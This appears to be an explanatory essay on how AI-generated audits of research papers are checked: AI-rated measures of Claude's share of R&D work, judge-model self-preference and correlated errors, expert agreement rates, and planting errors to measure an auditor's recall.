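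More than 90% of the work reached at least AL3, and none reached AL5. The share at AL4 had been below 1% in February. In *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Soni puts the starting point at 1% in March, which is compatible with the February figure.

Neither Mint nor Soni mentions any comparison of the models' ratings with ratings by people, so readers cannot calculate an error rate from their accounts. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks.

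The boundary between AL3 and AL4 matters most, because about two thirds of the work was at AL3, one step below "leads". Suppose the rating model correctly rates 90% of AL4 work but also rates 10% of the other work as AL4. The correction for an imperfect auditor then lowers the estimated AL4 share from 26% to 20%. If the model rates 20% of the other work as AL4, the estimate falls to about 9%.

The February figure is some evidence against errors that large. If the same model and instructions produced both figures, the model can't have wrongly rated more than about 1% of lower-level work as AL4 in February. But that work may have been easier to rate. If people were still writing most of the code themselves, few tasks would have been close to AL4, and the same model could make many more mistakes once most tasks are at AL3. If people rated a few hundred tasks from August without seeing the model's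 ratings, the comparison would show how large the error is.

In a different study, of how people use Claude Code, Anthropic did check a model's labels against automatically recorded data. The model read transcripts of working sessions and classified the purpose of each. More than 90% of the sessions it labelled as creating or changing code showed code changes in the recorded data. Automatic records are useful because no model has to interpret them. However, they can't show who led a piece of research, since a thousand changed lines could come from one broad request or from an engineer directing every step.

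Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that the company also thinks other AI developers could produce the same index, with third-party validation. Comparisons between companies would be meaningful only if their rating models separated AL3 from AL4 at the same point. Having each company's model rate a shared set of tasks would test that.

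METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has since used extensive access to Anthropic to examine how much AI speeds up the company's research (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). This differs from how much of the work AI leads, because Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks without saving much time if checking the results took people as long as doing the tasks themselves.

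METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers who can't see that evidence can't test METR's interpretation against the others.

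## How an audit's findings are themselves checked

When the evidence behind a flag is available, someone other than the auditor can check whether the flag is right. For example, an auditor model might read another version of the invented sleep study and raise this flag: "The result t(28) = 1.9, p = .03 is wrong, so the sleep programme had no effect." A person, a program or a judge model would then need to check it.

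### One flag from start to finish

The checker first looks for the quoted result and finds it in the paragraph on delayed recall, one of the study's three memory tests. If the auditor had invented the quotation, the checker could have rejected the flag at this step.

This step works badly for flags about missing information, because there is no passage to find. Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. Of the scientists' 260 comments about weaknesses of the AI reviewers, 37 described a reviewer saying something was missing when it was in the paper. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 objected that researchers had not corrected for a known bias in air-pollution models, although their manuscript included an equation for that correction. A checker who read only the sentence Claude quoted would have upheld the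 flag.

Next, the checker restates the flag as a claim that a calculation can test. The auditor claimed that the p-value is wrong and that the programme had no effect. The second claim wouldn't follow from the first, because a non-significant result doesn't show that an effect is zero. So the checker tests only the claim that a two-sided t-test with t = 1.9 and 28 degrees of freedom does not give p = .03. Restating a flag can also introduce an error, because a checker who turns a vague complaint into a precise, correct one credits the auditor with finding a mistake it never identified.

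The checker confirms the numbers in the original PDF, in case text conversion has garbled them. For numerical flags on clean copies, Zubeldia and colleagues had GPT-4.1 turn each flag into a specific calculation. A separate GPT-4.1 call confirmed that the numbers were in the paper, and Python did the arithmetic. The separate call catches invented numbers, but two calls to the same model can misread a table in the same way.

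The calculation has to allow for rounding, as statcheck does. The printed 1.9 could be anything from 1.85 to 1.95, which gives two-sided p-values from .061 to .075. The printed .03 could be anything from .025 to .035. These ranges don't overlap, so rounding can't explain the mismatch. Heavy rounding can hide real errors, though. If the paper had reported only "t = 2", the p-value could be from about .02 to .14, and many wrong p-values would pass.

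The checker now looks for innocent explanations:

- **A corrected p-value:** Correcting for three tests would make the p-value larger, and the printed one is too small.
- **Missing data:** If two people had skipped the test, there would be 26 degrees of freedom, and the p-value would still be about .07.
- **A one-sided test:** This would halve the p-value to between .031 and .037, which overlaps the printed range.

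Looking for an innocent explanation before reporting an error prevents many false accusations, but a determined checker can find an excuse for almost any error. An explanation should therefore fit the numbers and have some support in the paper, the data or the study plan. For example, a reported p-value may be correct only if the test was one-sided, even though the paper never mentions a one-sided test. In that case the explanation fits the numbers but still needs support from the data or the plan.

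Whether the conclusion changes depends on which test the paper used, because the one-sided p-value of about .034 is significant at the .05 level and the two-sided value of .068 is not. This flag should therefore be resolved quickly. If the paper had reported .08 where the calculation gives .07, neither value would be significant and a small correction would be enough. The .05 threshold can also make an error look more serious than it is, because p-values of .049 and .051 provide nearly the same evidence.

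Finally, the checker asks the authors about the flagged p-value. They may reply that they planned a one-sided test and forgot to say so. They have an obvious reason to give that answer, since choosing a one-sided test after seeing the result can halve the p-value. A plan dated before data collection would settle the question. If the plan specifies a one-sided test, the p-value is correct and the paper needs a sentence reporting that choice. If the plan specifies a two-sided test, the auditor was right about the p-value. If there is no plan, or the authors don't reply, the checker should record the flag as undecided.

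### What executed code can decide

Audits done by code are the easiest to check, because anyone can read the calculation and run it again. *Ignore the Writing* (2026), a proposal for changing peer review, would have machines verify the experimental record while people judge whether the research is worth pursuing. It argues that re-running an analysis tests rigour far better than a tired reviewer who skims the methods section. That is true for checking whether the data and code produce the reported numbers, but an analysis that uses the wrong method will also produce the same numbers when re-run.

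A check run in code can also give the wrong verdict if it starts from a false assumption. In the sleep study, a script that ran a two-sided test would correctly calculate a p-value of .068 and uphold the flag, but the assumption that the test was two-sided would be mistaken.

*Ignore the Writing* leaves open who should audit the verifiers. There is little evidence on how often such checks go wrong. Zubeldia and colleagues had a person check one paper's verdicts on whether reviews had found planted errors, but not the verdicts on numerical flags.

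### Whether judge models favour their own work

A model that judges its own flags may favour its own work. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested for this bias in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using questions with known answers. Eleven models each compared their own answers with those of seven other models. When Qwen2.5-72B got a maths problem wrong and the other model got it right, Qwen2.5-72B still preferred its own answer 86% of the time.

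That apparently strong favouritism may have another cause, since a model that has made a mistake will probably find the same mistake convincing in someone else's work. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separated the two explanations by repeating four earlier sets of experiments, including the one by Chen and colleagues, and replacing the judge's wrong answer with an equally wrong answer from another model. On average, the judges' difficulty with hard questions accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant.

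Some favouritism remained. In one test of chatbot answers, Gemma 2 9B chose its own worse answer 43.5% of the time, 22.9 percentage points more often than it chose comparable answers from other models.

The two studies also had different results for one remedy. Chen and colleagues found that judges showed less harmful self-preference when they reasoned at length before deciding. Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence for this in their controlled test, but they asked ordinary models to reason step by step, while Chen and colleagues also used models trained for long reasoning. Both studies used models that are now old.

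Newer judges showed no favouritism towards reviewers from their own company in the tests on planted errors, where they had an answer key. Zubeldia and colleagues supported this with a second check, which looked at cases where only one of three judges credited a reviewer with finding a planted error. Without favouritism, that judge would come from the reviewer's own company about a third of the time. The actual share was 17% in astrophysics and 24% in machine learning.

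Choosing a judge from another company solves only a small part of the problem for an audit. Whether the judge would have made the same mistake as the auditor matters more.

### Why unanimous judges can be wrong

Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

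A judge's own mistakes bias its verdicts. In the same study, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given it too. They underrated more accurate models because they couldn't recognise correct answers to questions they had got wrong. In an audit, a weak judge may likewise reject a strong auditor's best flags.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which are a cheaper and faster way to score work against a list of criteria, and found that even these different kinds of judge shared errors. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even at high effort. Some of these may not be true errors, because the human raters who set the standard disagreed with each other.

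One way to express the loss of information is to ask how many independent judges a panel is worth. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of r, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* uses this approximation:

effective number of judges = n / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

The study's main panel had ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which made the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. A pair of them was wrong together 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. By a rough calculation, when one was wrong, a given other one was also wrong about 60% of the time. These judges were comparing chatbot answers, so the exact figures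 may not apply to statistical flags.

Suppose three judges are each wrong about 8% of flags. If their mistakes were independent, all three would be wrong together about once in 2,000 flags. But suppose that 5% of flags contain a trap that fools every judge, such as a correction explained only in an appendix they didn't receive, and that their other mistakes are independent. All three would then be wrong about one flag in 20, and they would be unanimous each time. Adding a hundred more judges with the same blind spot wouldn't help. (The correlation in this example is about 0.6, close to the measured 0.56.)

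A more varied panel provides more independent evidence, but its verdicts aren't necessarily more accurate. When *Agreement Overstates Evidence* combined six leading models with five weaker open ones, the panel provided as much evidence as 3.8 independent judges. Its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. The paper recommends using a small set of trusted examples to measure each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes that judges share. In an audit, people must therefore check some flags before anyone relies on a panel's votes.

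### How far experts agree

Judge models are usually evaluated against human judgments, but people also disagree with each other. In the study by Kim and colleagues, two scientists working in the paper's subfield independently rated 908 of the criticisms. The table compares the scientists' agreement with each other to Claude Opus 4.7's agreement with them.

| Question about a criticism | Two scientists agreed | Claude Opus 4.7 and scientists agreed |
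|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | 85.8% | 87.9% |
| How significant is it, on three levels? | 59.9% | 56.7% |
| Is there enough evidence for it? | 88.0% | 85.6% |

Much of the 85.8% agreement on correctness could have arisen by chance, because the scientists accepted most criticisms. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was only 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Kim and colleagues prefer another statistic, which is better suited to lopsided ratings and gives 0.82.

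The lower value is more relevant to an audit, because the purpose of checking flags is to find the wrong ones. If both scientists rejected criticisms equally often, the published figures imply that each rejected about 11%. When one scientist rejected a criticism, the other agreed only about a third of the time. So an auditor's flag shouldn't count as false just because one expert rejected it.

By the same calculation, a judge that accepted every criticism would agree with a scientist about 89% of the time, slightly more often than the judge model, Claude Opus 4.7, did. Claude's agreement rate is as high as a second expert's, but that is weak evidence that it can recognise a wrong criticism.

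Judges do much better when they have an answer key. Zubeldia and colleagues had a person check a panel of models' decisions on one paper, and the person and the panel agreed on 127 of 132 decisions about whether a review had found a planted error. In all five disagreements, the panel credited a detection that the person rejected. Those five were about 11% of the 46 detections the panel credited.

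Expert checking is also slow. The scientists spent 469 hours on their ratings, about seven minutes per rating. At that rate, checking 10,000 flags would take about 1,200 hours, and flags that involve calculations or missing data could take much longer.

None of these studies tested whether a model's confident wording sways the person who checks the errors it reports. Some reviewers at the AAAI conference said an AI review had changed their view of a paper, but the review may have either pointed out a real problem or persuaded them of a false one. OpenAI's engineers could consult the automated analysis of each coding task, but its influence on them is unknown because there was no comparison group that worked without it.

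### When judges prefer an AI review

A judge can also compare whole reviews without checking any of the claims in them. Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard used this method in 2026 on reviews from rapidPeer, a service that pays academics to review colleagues' drafts before submission. Times Higher Education reports that they took 134 human reviews of 124 papers and had Anthropic's Claude Opus write an equivalent review for each. GPT-5.5 then compared each pair using rapidPeer's criteria and preferred the AI review every time.

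Three former editors of leading journals judged ten randomly chosen pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time. If each editor judged all ten, that is 26 of 30 verdicts. Even if all 30 were independent, the true rate could plausibly be between 70% and 95%. The result still favours the AI reviews. King was surprised, having expected to find a good justification for human reviewing. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

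Musgrave, a political scientist, criticised the study in a newsletter after reading it and having Claude Opus 5.5 review it. The most serious objection is that neither the editors nor GPT-5.5 had access to the papers under review. If so, they could judge whether a criticism was clear and sounded important, but usually not whether it was true. A reviewer who wrongly complained that a study had no control group might get a better rating than one who correctly questioned a small detail.

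Musgrave also points out that the study had no placebo test to show whether the judges were responding to a review's form or its substance. Such a test could replace some true criticisms in the AI reviews with false ones of the same length and style. If the judges preferred the altered reviews just as often, their preference would be little evidence that the reviews were accurate.

The objection to the scoring criteria is weaker. Musgrave argues that a good human review picks out the most important points instead of covering a whole checklist. But the reviewers were writing for rapidPeer, so its criteria are a reasonable standard for them, even if a journal editor might want something different.

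According to King, the study identified greater accuracy as one of the benefits of AI review. Ratings from judges who can't see the papers are poor evidence for that claim. In the study by Kim and colleagues, scientists who had the papers found that a review can be better overall while containing more false claims. They rated 86.2% of GPT-5.2's criticisms correct, compared with 92.3% for each paper's best human reviewer. Yet they rated 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer. An author looking for useful suggestions might reasonably choose GPT-5.2, but its lower rate of correct criticisms matters more to someone who plans to publish a list of errors.

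King and Worthington suggest that some journals could stop using human reviewers routinely. An editor would instead read the paper, an AI review and the author's response, and ask for a human review only when necessary. Authors would be good at refuting false flags, because they know their work and want to defend it, but they would have much less reason to point out a serious error the AI missed.

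### Safeguards during an audit

An organisation can measure an audit's accuracy while the audit is running. Someone outside the auditing team plants errors in copies of some papers, then adds these and some unaltered copies of other papers to the batch. If the auditor finds 40 of 50 planted errors, its recall is 80%, with a 95% interval from 67% to 89%. A person checks any flags on the unaltered copies, since some may mark real errors. The planted errors should resemble the ones the audit is looking for, even if those take more work to plant. Whoever plants them also needs to keep a list of the altered copies, so that no planted error enters the published results.

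The same method can test the judges. The organiser adds false flags, worded as confidently as the real ones, and counts how many the judges uphold. To find out whether the wording sways the judges, the organiser could give half of them the model's full explanation and the other half only the passage and the restated claim.

A second audit is most useful when its auditor can't see the first one's flags. The person who checked verdicts for Zubeldia and colleagues, for example, didn't know what the panel had decided or which system had written each review. The overlap between two blind audits also gives the rough estimate of missed errors described earlier, but it is usually too low if both auditors are language models.

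Running the same auditor several times helps if the team uses the runs to find more candidate errors. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of flagging a certain error in each run. There is a 67% chance that at least one of five independent runs flags it, but only a 6% chance that three or more do. Keeping only the flags that most runs agree on would discard nearly all detections of that error. Checking every flag from all five runs finds many more errors but also means checking more false flags.

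The team should keep a record of each flag:

- the passage and the restated claim
- the code and its output
- the exact prompt and model version
- the verdict, who made it and why

Companies retire old models, so storing the prompt isn't enough to make an audit reproducible. Zubeldia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody will be able to reproduce their results exactly once the commercial models they used are gone. They published the errors they planted and the records of their verdicts, so others can still examine individual decisions. King and Worthington want authors to submit a log of their discussions with the AI and to explain which criticisms they rejected. Musgrave could not find such a log with King and Worthington's own paper.

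### Which checks can expose which errors

The table shows how four checks apply to the five types of analysis error. In a new analysis, someone starts again from the question and the data without following the original code.

| Error | Recomputing from printed numbers | Re-running the original code | New analysis | Expert reading of the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope: answers a different question | No | No | Yes, if the analyst doesn't copy the paper's choice of outcome | Yes, by comparing the question with what the authors measured |
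| Variable: uses the wrong data column | Only if a mean, total or sample size conflicts with another | No | Yes, if the columns have clear labels | Rarely |
| Function: uses or applies the wrong method | Sometimes, if the paper gives enough detail to calculate the right test | No | Yes, if the analyst chooses a suitable method | Often, if the authors describe the method |
| Relationship: misjudges how variables are connected | No | No | Only if the analyst accounts for the missing factor and the data include it | Often, with knowledge of the subject |
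| Conclusion: makes a claim that doesn't follow | Partly, since a confidence interval can show that a large effect is still possible | No | No, because the result can be the same | Yes, by comparing the claim with the result |

Re-running the code exposes none of these errors unless someone also reads the code, where a wrong column or test may be easy to see. Re-running is the right way to check whether the authors' code produces the numbers in the paper.
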